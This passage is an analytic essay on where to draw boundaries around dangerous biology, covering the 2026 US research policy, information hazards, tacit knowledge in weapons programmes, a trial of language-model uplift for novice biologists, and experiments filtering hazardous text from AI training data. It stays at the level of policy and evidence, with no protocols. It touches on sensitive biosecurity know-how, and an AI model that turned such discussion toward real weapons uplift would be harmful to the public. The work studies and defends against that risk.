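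| July 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven listed outcomes that could have significant negative consequences for society | Funding banned, with review of possible cases |

*Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) describes the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, contrasts the new policy with older rules built around a limited list of pathogens, though that description fits the 2012 policy better than the 2017 one. The new policy drops the list of pathogens but keeps a list of seven outcomes, which are nearly the same as those in the NSABB's 2006 draft.

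The biggest change is in how the government uses the list. In 2006 the working group wanted "careful consideration" for research with these outcomes. In 2026 the government refuses to fund such research if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The 2006 draft also exempted work on immunity that had a clinical or agricultural justification, whereas the new policy has only a general instruction, in a footnote, to weigh the value of medical countermeasures. One of the banned outcomes is bringing back an extinct pathogen, so the government will not pay anyone to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. *Science* published the virus's reconstructed genome in 2005, when, as the National Research Council reported, many scientists thought the benefits of open publication far outweighed the risk.

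Without a list of pathogens, the policy's scope depends almost entirely on the phrase about consequences. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so ordinary bread mould would qualify. Nobody is likely to ban research on it, because making it hardier would not do serious damage to society. But scientists can check whether a pathogen is on a list far more easily than they can estimate damage to society. The policy helps somewhat by excluding outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely, which is close to the old test of reasonable anticipation.

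The ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary from the US health department's preparedness office, calls the policy a "single, clear standard". However, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as worrying that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but objects that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

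The projects already on hold lend these complaints some support. According to 虎嗅网, 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain paused, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If the aim was to isolate a small part of biology that could cause mass harm, it seems odd that so many of the paused projects concern tuberculosis.

A category that works for review can work badly as a ban. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of 100,000 projects are dangerous, and that a screening rule flags 90 of them along with 2 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 1,998 harmless projects, so about 96 percent of those flagged are safe. This is tolerable if a specialist spends an afternoon reading each flagged proposal, but very harmful if the research has to stop.

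The 2026 policy does keep a second stage, in which a single independent panel reviews research that might produce a listed outcome. The panel should normally report within 90 days and has to establish that the work is not in the banned class. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praises this stage because no set of lists could cover everything biologists might do. The penalties, however, push scientists towards caution. A scientist who fails to recognize and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years, while one who reports too much loses some months. Sensible researchers will stay well within the policy's written limits, and some will abandon harmless projects that fall near them.

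As of early October 2026, most of the system does not exist yet. The policy's deadlines are 18 October for the panel, 17 November for guidance to institutions, and 16 January 2027 for the institutions' own review bodies. The suspension from 2025 continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published in September, urged the agencies to adopt objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could use to review projects. The government has also promised to revisit the policy at least every four years, so it too expects the boundary to change.

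### Information hazards

The policy's definition of negative consequences for society includes an "information hazard". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds, which need different boundaries. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already public.

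Data hazards support the case for marking off a small dangerous part, because a journal or database can withhold a file without restricting the surrounding science. An idea hazard may be just as small, but it is much harder to contain because one person can pass it to another in a sentence.

Gregory Lewis and colleagues applied the theory to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They argued that existing security rules, designed mainly for materials, handle information badly. They suggested that scientists look for hazards before doing the work, compare how much the information would help good and bad actors, and then release it in the way that most favours the good ones. Gronvall, the critic of the 2026 policy, was a co-author, so a person can believe that some biological information is hazardous and still think the government has drawn the category far too widely.

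Comparing how much a finding would help good and bad actors can point to options besides publishing or withholding it. Suppose that a finding would help vaccine makers a great deal and attackers slightly less. Telling the vaccine makers first could capture most of the benefit of publication with a fraction of the risk, much as computer security researchers warn a software company about a flaw before they announce it. This possibility weakens the claim that restricting information to hinder weapons work must hold back science equally, because the loss to science depends on how people restrict the information as well as on what it is. The bird flu dispute shows that somebody has to set up the private channel beforehand.

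Lewis and colleagues discuss one case involving botulinum toxin. In 2013 researchers in California reported what seemed to be a new type of the toxin, and a journal published their work without the gene sequence because no antitoxin appeared to exist. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin worked. The restriction had covered only the sequence, and it was no longer justified once scientists knew more. A boundary based on "current understanding" should change in roughly this way, although the understanding the journal acted on turned out to be wrong.

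Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has taken the idea of concentrated danger furthest. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) and earlier work, he argued that the most hazardous fact about a virus may be that it could start a pandemic. He thinks many trained people could already make use of such a virus if they knew which one to choose. He therefore opposes programmes that search for potential pandemic viruses and rank them, even when the purpose is to prepare vaccines. On this view, the dangerous part of virology can be as small as the name of one virus, and nearly everything else can stay open. His argument depends heavily on many people having the necessary skill, which other specialists dispute. Ending these programmes would also deprive health agencies of a ranking they want for deciding which vaccines to develop first.

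### Grading data by level

The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Officials will instead convene a group to monitor how AI and biology interact, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. The government has therefore marked off laboratory projects but not yet the data that AI models learn from.

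*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes a line of that second kind. It and a related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The scheme assigns each type of pathogen data a level based on how much training on it would be expected to add to an AI model's dangerous capabilities, and applies stricter technical controls at higher levels. It has separate arrangements for data that scientists have not yet produced.

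The proposal covers biological data in general, including the measurements and sequences used to train specialised models, so its scope is far wider than the scientific prose in a language model's training data. But it rests on the same claim as the NSABB's criterion, that a small part carries most of the added danger. *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution featuring co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the restricted share at an estimated 1 percent. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. The abstract in *Science* says only that they endorsed an appeal to prevent misuse of such AI systems, so their signatures may not show agreement with the framework's particular levels.

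The 1 percent figure is an estimate of how much data the scheme would restrict. It doesn't measure the danger in the other 99 percent. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, favours tiered access but calls it an open question whether controls can focus on data about human pathogens or will have to cover broader biology. If they have to extend much further, the claim that the dangerous part is small becomes much weaker.

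Grading has a clear advantage over the line the board tried to draw in 2011, because reviewers can assign a whole type of data to a level before anyone produces it, instead of arguing over passages in a finished paper while its authors wait. But one type may contain both dangerous and urgently needed data, a problem that a University of Virginia researcher raised in the otherwise sympathetic essay *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Vaccine developers began work within days after scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, so even a short delay for access checks would have mattered. Data on how mutations change a virus pose a similar problem, because they were useful for tracking new variants but are also close to what the scheme is meant to protect. An emergency exemption could help if officials agreed on it beforehand.

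### Whether a list of dangers shows people where to look

Anyone who marks off a dangerous part has to tell other people where it is. This may backfire by creating what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. He warned that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. In a 1999 memo, for example, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison later found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

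How much a list helps an attacker depends on how far it narrows the search. The seven outcomes in US policy narrow it very little, since anyone planning an attack with a disease already knows that a more contagious or less treatable one would do more harm. The Fink committee also published a similar list in 2004, so repeating it now adds almost nothing. A list of ten especially dangerous papers would narrow the search far more. The Fink committee counted 491,620 biomedical articles from 2001 alone, and a reader who knew which ten to open would have cut the search by a factor of about 49,000.

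A rule-maker can therefore publish broad categories fairly safely and keep the specific examples private. But scientists learn what a vague phrase means largely from examples, so keeping them private makes the rule harder to follow, and vagueness is the main complaint about the 2026 policy. Private guidance for trained reviewers would ease the problem but make their decisions harder for outsiders to check.

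The objection has less force against graded data if the controls are already in place when the grade becomes public. Someone who learns that a new dataset is at the highest level still has to get past the access checks. If anyone can already download the data, the same label would help people looking for dangerous data find it. A company that filters its training data can avoid the problem by keeping its list of removed documents secret, but outside biologists would then have no direct way to see how much ordinary science it had removed.

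## The case that understanding falls short of a weapon

Some historians and social scientists who have studied how weapons programmes worked from day to day argue that the programmes needed practised skill, stable teams, competent managers and years of trial and error, which nobody can get from a paper. They therefore doubt an assumption shared by both sides of the argument about boundaries, that the danger lies mainly in what someone could read. In their view, science and weapons capability are separable because someone can understand how a weapon works without being able to build one.

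The best-known proponents of this view are Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the US and Soviet programmes, and Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, who studied synthetic biology at King's College London. They think governments worry too much about pathogens and published data, and too little about the people who would have to use them.

### Skill that no protocol contains

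Their central idea is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practicing and working with others. Written instructions do not fully convey it because people have not put it into words, and perhaps could not. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two scholars of nuclear weapons, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define the opposite, explicit knowledge, as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". Anyone can copy explicit knowledge and send it to a stranger.

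Even moving a drop of liquid takes practice. Biologists do it with a pipette, a hand-held tool that draws up and releases very small volumes. A protocol may read "pipette gently", but Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that the right touch depends on the liquid, the position of the tip, the speed of the movement and even the humidity of the room. Students sometimes try more than 50 times before they get it right. Amateurs in Manchester had the same trouble when they tested a home-made machine for copying DNA. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) report in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that the group's hardest job was getting the samples into a gel with a pipette, and that the more practised members said they had needed weeks to learn it.

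Jefferson and colleagues take their classification of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins. Some tacit knowledge is "weak", meaning that a scientist could write it down but hasn't. Some is bodily, like pipetting, and each person has to learn it by practice. The rest is collective, spread across a team so that no single member has all of it. An adviser who only answered questions, whether human or machine, could pass on much of the weak kind, but would struggle to teach bodily skill and could hardly replace a team.

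Undergraduates run into the problem in iGEM, an international competition in which teams build biological systems in living cells. One student hoped to get some laboratory experience but gave up after a few weeks, because the project left no time to learn the basics and the laboratory work went to people who already knew how to do it.

Vogel found something similar when she interviewed the scientists who made the artificial poliovirus. According to Jefferson and colleagues, she learned that the experiment had depended on craft-like techniques, and that the difficulty was not apparent from the published protocols. Professionals also carried out the much faster synthesis of a similar virus a year later, so we can infer little from its speed about what an amateur could do.

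### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

The best historical evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where weapons producers struggled despite having nearly everything a document could give them. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the staff could not close the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant and its workforce took three more years of testing. Stepnogorsk needed five years to achieve production, and the finished weapon differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon ran into similar trouble when its designers transferred it to another facility.

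Ben Ouagrham-Gormley infers that the knowledge behind a weapon is held by individuals, by teams and in the habits of an organisation. When a team breaks up, its members keep their individual knowledge, but their collective knowledge tends to disappear. In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on how managers organise the work. Covert programmes suffer most because people who must hide their work cannot share knowledge freely. Her book of the same name (2015) describes weapons development as difficult, lengthy and expensive, with results that rarely match the investment.

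Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016) reviews that book and discusses its cases. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages and secrecy led people to concentrate on following "correct" procedures, and some faked results. The US programme suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. Olvera reports that it had an estimated $1 billion and specialists including doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It also had a well-equipped laboratory and a large scientific library. But Jefferson and colleagues conclude that it never caused any disease with a biological agent and did not take even the first substantive step towards an effective weapon. Its specialists had no experience of the particular tasks involved. According to Eden and colleagues,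 the cult also lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

This history is limited as evidence. The Soviet programme eventually succeeded, and Lynn Eden's introduction to the roundtable cites a report that the programme produced "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria. Missing skill delayed it by years, but a state with tens of thousands of staff could sustain the work for that long. Aum was one organisation, and a better-run group might have got further. The skill barrier also doesn't stop people who already have the skill, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters probably did.

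Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?*, attribute the scarcity of biological weapons mainly to their lack of military usefulness, and to a lesser extent to international norms. They count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. If governments rarely tried hard, their failures are weaker evidence of how hard the task is, and so weaker support for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

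### The same argument about the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) had already made a parallel case about physics in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon lies in designers' unwritten knowledge and practical skill. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" become uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing, because the surviving records would not be enough to copy the old weapons.

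Many Manhattan Project physicists thought that the hard part of building the bomb would be producing plutonium or enriched uranium, according to an article in The Independent. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had badly underestimated.

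The Fink committee treated scarce material as the main obstacle to nuclear weapons and found no equivalent in biology. MacKenzie and Spinardi add a second obstacle, the need for tacit knowledge, which biology may well share. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this obstacle is greater in biology. She writes that nuclear materials have "physically predictable properties", whereas living organisms evolve and react to how people handle them.

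Even if Howard Morland did derive the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, describing it correctly in his article left him very far from being able to build one.

### Which of the four claims survive

The derivation claim, that anyone who knows the general science can work out the dangerous part, is false for finished weapons. The staff at Stepnogorsk had the protocols and samples as well as the general science, and they still could not produce the weapon without help. A narrower version holds, because someone who understands biology well might still work out a missing piece of information, even if they could never act on it. This version is the one that matters for a language model, which deals mostly in information.

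The claim that legitimate science and weapons work overlap still holds, and is perhaps a little stronger, because they share skills as well as facts. A student who learns to pipette, for example, acquires a skill that both vaccine makers and weapons makers need.

The scholars of tacit knowledge think that sorting texts into safe and dangerous ones matters less than people suppose, though they give no reason to think that anyone can do it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would instead use export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to make expertise harder to acquire and programmes harder to hold together.

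Their work also doesn't settle the shared-cost claim, which depends on what legitimate scientists lose. But if a withheld paper would have given an attacker little practical help, even a small loss to science is hard to justify. In the roundtable, Philip Egert notes, for example, that one of the experiments in the bird flu dispute took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and that an eight-page article could not capture the skill of the large team behind it. A second team would probably need much less time, though, since it would know what result to look for.

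This scholarship only partly supports the case for filtering an AI model's training data. If general biology is not enough to build a weapon, a developer could leave it in the training data. But the scholarship also implies that the specialised texts are not enough either, so removing them may prevent less harm than the filter's designers hope.

A simple model shows how much less. Suppose that a group succeeds only if it has the information, the skill and the organisation, with probabilities *k*, *s* and *o*, and suppose that these are independent:

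*P* = *k* × *s* × *o*

A filter that halves *k* halves *P*, however small *s* may be, so text can matter even when skill is the bottleneck. The absolute gain may still be tiny. If *k* is 0.8, *s* is 0.01 and *o* is 0.1, halving *k* cuts the chance of success from 8 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Whether that reduction justifies the filter's drawbacks depends on how many groups try and how many people a success would kill.

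But the three factors are probably not independent. Highly skilled people can often find or reconstruct missing information, so a filter hardly affects them. People with no skill fail no matter what they read. A filter should matter most for those in between, who could follow good instructions but not produce them. Nobody knows how many such people want to cause mass harm, and a model that taught practical skill would increase their number.

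### Whether a model can put skill into words

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, say that safety assessments mistakenly assume that developing a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. In the final version, which RAND published in December 2025, they discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They draw on this case, and on past efforts to document work with viruses, to identify "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recreating poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate.

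The bomb-maker is a good counterexample to the idea that only a trained team can do difficult technical work. But he worked with chemicals, which do not evolve or die, and his success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The dialogues are also incomplete evidence, because a novice might be unable to use a model's answer even if an expert finds it accurate.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that analysts of this kind define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that better tools could write down. She grants that some tacit knowledge fits this description. But a user without a background in the field cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even perfect instructions do not give anyone manual skill or adapt a procedure to local equipment. The dispute is partly about definitions, since no text can supply tacit knowledge if "tacit" means "impossible to put into words". The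 important question is how much of the skill for a given task is tacit in that sense, and only an experiment can answer it.

Some engineers hope to make the skill unnecessary. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called synthetic biology a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues doubt that this effort has got very far. At a workshop they held, participants pointed out that manufacturers assemble aeroplanes from standard parts, yet a member of the public cannot build one and fly it. In a companion paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, the same three scholars describe the awkward consequence that outsiders pose less of a threat if tacit knowledge remains important, but a growing one if engineers succeed in making biology easy. A company that advertises its AI model as a laboratory coach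 faces the same difficulty, since the threat would grow with the model's success.

Automation may matter more than explanation in the long run. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer eventually, although specialists still have to calibrate today's systems for each new procedure. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, defends its focus on knowledge partly by arguing that automation and outsourcing may weaken the other obstacles. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), however, argues that access to information is only one part of a chain that also includes physical work, and that the models available at the time added little to an internet search. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI-driven science in general in *Agentic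 Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, arguing that as ideas become almost effortless to produce, the money and equipment for testing them become the scarce resource.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to measure practical knowledge directly. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous but close to the hazardous kind. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the questions need an image and the other 107 are text-only. Experts answered 21.1 percent of the text-only questions correctly. Leading models now outperform experts on benchmarks of this general type.

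If troubleshooting is tacit knowledge, models evidently have some of it, because people have written down more of their practical know-how than the scholars' examples suggest. But expert virologists got almost four in five of the text questions wrong, so the test probably measures something different from the ability to run an experiment. At the bench, a virologist can try again, ask a colleague or notice that something looks odd.

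### A randomized trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory by measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests.

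Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, from pipetting and growing cells to producing a harmless virus. The tasks stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but supplied no protocols or technical teaching, and participants had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

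| Measure | With models | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main endpoint) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | Significant (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.4 times the success rate (0.74 to 2.62) |

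The pooled estimate came from an analysis the team added afterwards because so few people had finished the harder tasks. It combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. If a novice with only the internet had a 10 percent chance of completing a task, the same novice with a model would have a chance of about 14 percent, though the interval is wide, from about 7 to 26 percent. The analysis put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent.

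Several findings here support scholars of tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if people learn skills by watching others. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and users' confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers, and novices with models requested the right materials no more often than people without them.

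However, the headline result cannot show that models are useless, because only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. With more time, some of them might have finished the tasks, or they might have got stuck a little later.

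The results of the internet-only group count against the tacit-knowledge view. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the group managed it without a teacher or a model. Five people completed the whole core sequence. At least some of this skill is easier to pick up alone than the literature suggests. But the group had a fully equipped laboratory, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified. Nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide from the police or keep a team together, so the trial left out most of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks makes real programmes fail.

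The trial does not support people who fear a large effect either. Its interval includes the possibility of no effect, and an average effect above the upper end of 2.62 times is unlikely for the novices and models tested. The interval does not limit what a trained biologist or an unusually able novice could do with a model. A developer setting its own risk thresholds would want a worst-case figure, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating theirs as one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

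The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences, a kind of work the trial's models did badly, and they expect novices to get better at using models. A repeat with 2026 models would need many more participants. By a standard calculation, it would need about 320 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6 percent completion rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. Researchers could use fewer if they measured how far each person got instead of counting only those who finished.

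## Whether filtering can remove the hazard and keep the biology

Developers can test part of the inseparability claim by training two otherwise identical language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the hazardous part. If weapons-relevant knowledge is inseparable from ordinary biology, the second model should be worse at both. If the two can be separated, it should lack the hazardous knowledge but keep the rest.

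Three teams published experiments of this kind between August 2025 and early 2026. In all three, the filtered models lost a substantial part of the target knowledge and very little else that the researchers measured. But none of the teams checked whether a model could keep the harmless part of virology, the field where harmless and hazardous knowledge are hardest to tell apart.

### The benchmark that defines the hazard

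An exam in weapon-making would itself be dangerous, so researchers test proxy knowledge. Two of the three teams used the WMDP benchmark. Subject experts wrote the 1,273 multiple-choice questions in its biology section, which cover dual-use biology and laboratory techniques. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this knowledge as related to biological threats "yet harmless".

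Many of the questions would suit an ordinary graduate course. One asks which viral vector (a modified virus that carries genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which anyone developing a gene therapy would want to know. Another concerns mutations like those at issue in the 2011 bird flu dispute, and knowing about them may also help with surveillance.

The benchmark also comes with two collections of research papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. One holds 24,453 papers on the hazardous topics, as examples of the forget domain, and the other holds 66,360 papers on general biology, as examples of a retain domain. The forget collection therefore consists of published science, most of it presumably written for ordinary scientific reasons, so the overlap claim is true of this material before anyone trains a model. The experiments can show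 only how far the overlap extends and how much knowledge of other biology a model loses when a filter removes it.

### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had to sort about 410 million web documents for the main part of training, far too many for people to read. They built a cheap test and a more careful one:

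1. A language model read 15,231 of the forget papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. After further checks the list had 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of them went on to the second stage, and the other 92 percent or so stayed in the training data.
2. A small classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document and estimated the probability that it belonged to the forget domain. The filter dropped documents that scored above a threshold.

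The whole procedure added less than 1 percent to the computing cost of training a model.

The word list shows how much the two vocabularies overlap. A published sample of 100 terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", all common in ordinary medical writing. The team kept a term if forget papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences, so a term could stay on the list even if it was more common in general biology. On one test set the list caught 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets.

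The team then trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion tokens were general web text. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, contained more scientific papers and exam-style questions.

The strictest filter dropped every document the word list flagged, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. When the classifier also checked the flagged annealing documents, it cleared nearly half of them, and the share removed fell to 4.96 percent. With a more lenient threshold, this two-stage filter removed less than 1 percent of the pretraining documents. The percentages depend heavily on the filter's settings and don't measure how much of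 biology is dangerous.

The researchers tested proxy knowledge in two formats, after discarding questions that suited each format badly. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt contains the question and all four answers. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers calculate which of the four answers is the most likely continuation according to the model. Random guessing scores 25 percent in both. They also used MMLU, a common exam-style test of general knowledge.

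| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

In the cloze format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In the multiple-choice format, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. One model, filtered with the word list in pretraining and both stages in annealing, scored 9 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model.

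Filtering barely changed the general scores. The three filtered models in the table scored 0.1 to 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model, and two of them scored higher than it on the average of four general tests. Removing text on viruses is unlikely to improve a model's reading comprehension, so differences of this size are probably mostly chance variation between training runs.

This result is partly due to the experiment's design. The filtered models trained more than once on some of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. A developer with text to spare can also make up for what it removes, but filtering would weaken a model more if its developer had already used every good document on the subject.

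### The biology that the test leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to check whether the filter preserved ordinary biology knowledge. They excluded MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap too much with WMDP. They describe the filter's effects on general capabilities as minor.

This was reasonable, because they wanted to know whether the filter damaged subjects it was not aimed at, and a lower virology score could have meant either that the filter was working or that it was removing too much. But the dispute over dual-use research is mostly about subjects like virology. People who think that vaccine research and weapons research are inseparable would not expect a filter aimed at viruses to reduce a model's knowledge of photosynthesis.

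A model can also lose all its knowledge of one subject with little change in its average score across many. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counted equally and a model's virology score fell from 50 percent to the 25 percent expected from guessing, its overall average would fall by less than half a point.

The classifier's training examples had a similar gap, because keyword filtering had removed papers on the benchmark's hazardous topics from WMDP's general biology set. The examples therefore included many clear cases but probably few borderline ones, such as a paper on how a vaccine strain loses its virulence. The team added lecture transcripts, exams and web pages to vary the form of the examples, but this did little to fill the gap in subject matter.

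O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using such a filter would have to define the boundary carefully, and that attempts usually leave grey areas. "We do not confront this challenge here," they write, and they take an existing benchmark, WMDP, as their target. The experiment therefore relies on WMDP's definition of what is hazardous, and shows that software that needs little compute can follow such a definition fairly well. This is encouraging for anyone who already has a boundary, but it does not show that the boundary is in the right place or will stay valid.

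The paper also suggests why the filter worked as well as it did. When other researchers removed toxic language from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differed because a model needs no specialist text to be rude, whereas a precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them is much less likely to learn it. If they are right, filtering should work best on hazards that consist of particular facts, and much less well on a general ability to reason about biology.

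### Medicine as a stand-in

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. They chose a harmless subject because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Medicine is a useful stand-in because it is closely related to biology, and ordinary exam questions can test how much biology a model still knows.

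They also compared two ways of filtering. The usual way keeps or drops whole documents, which is crude because a web page about farming may include two sentences on food poisoning. In their training data, a document-level classifier labelled 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77 percent of all documents contained at least one medical token. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still lets a lot of medical text through. Even small amounts of remaining text can matter. In 2019 Radford and others found that a model trained on English pages picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

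The alternative is to filter individual tokens. A classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to decide whether it is medical, since "virus" may mean a germ or a computer program. In one version, the model still receives the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. After filtering, the largest models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or non-science subjects. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, varying how much text each method removed. When both methods reduced performance in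 medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance in biology less.

This comparison bears on the shared-cost claim because both filters targeted the same subject, but the more precise one removed less biology. At least some of the harm to neighbouring science therefore came from imprecise filtering and could be avoided with a more precise filter. The slight loss that remained might come from classifier errors or from a real dependence of biology on medicine, and the experiment cannot show which.

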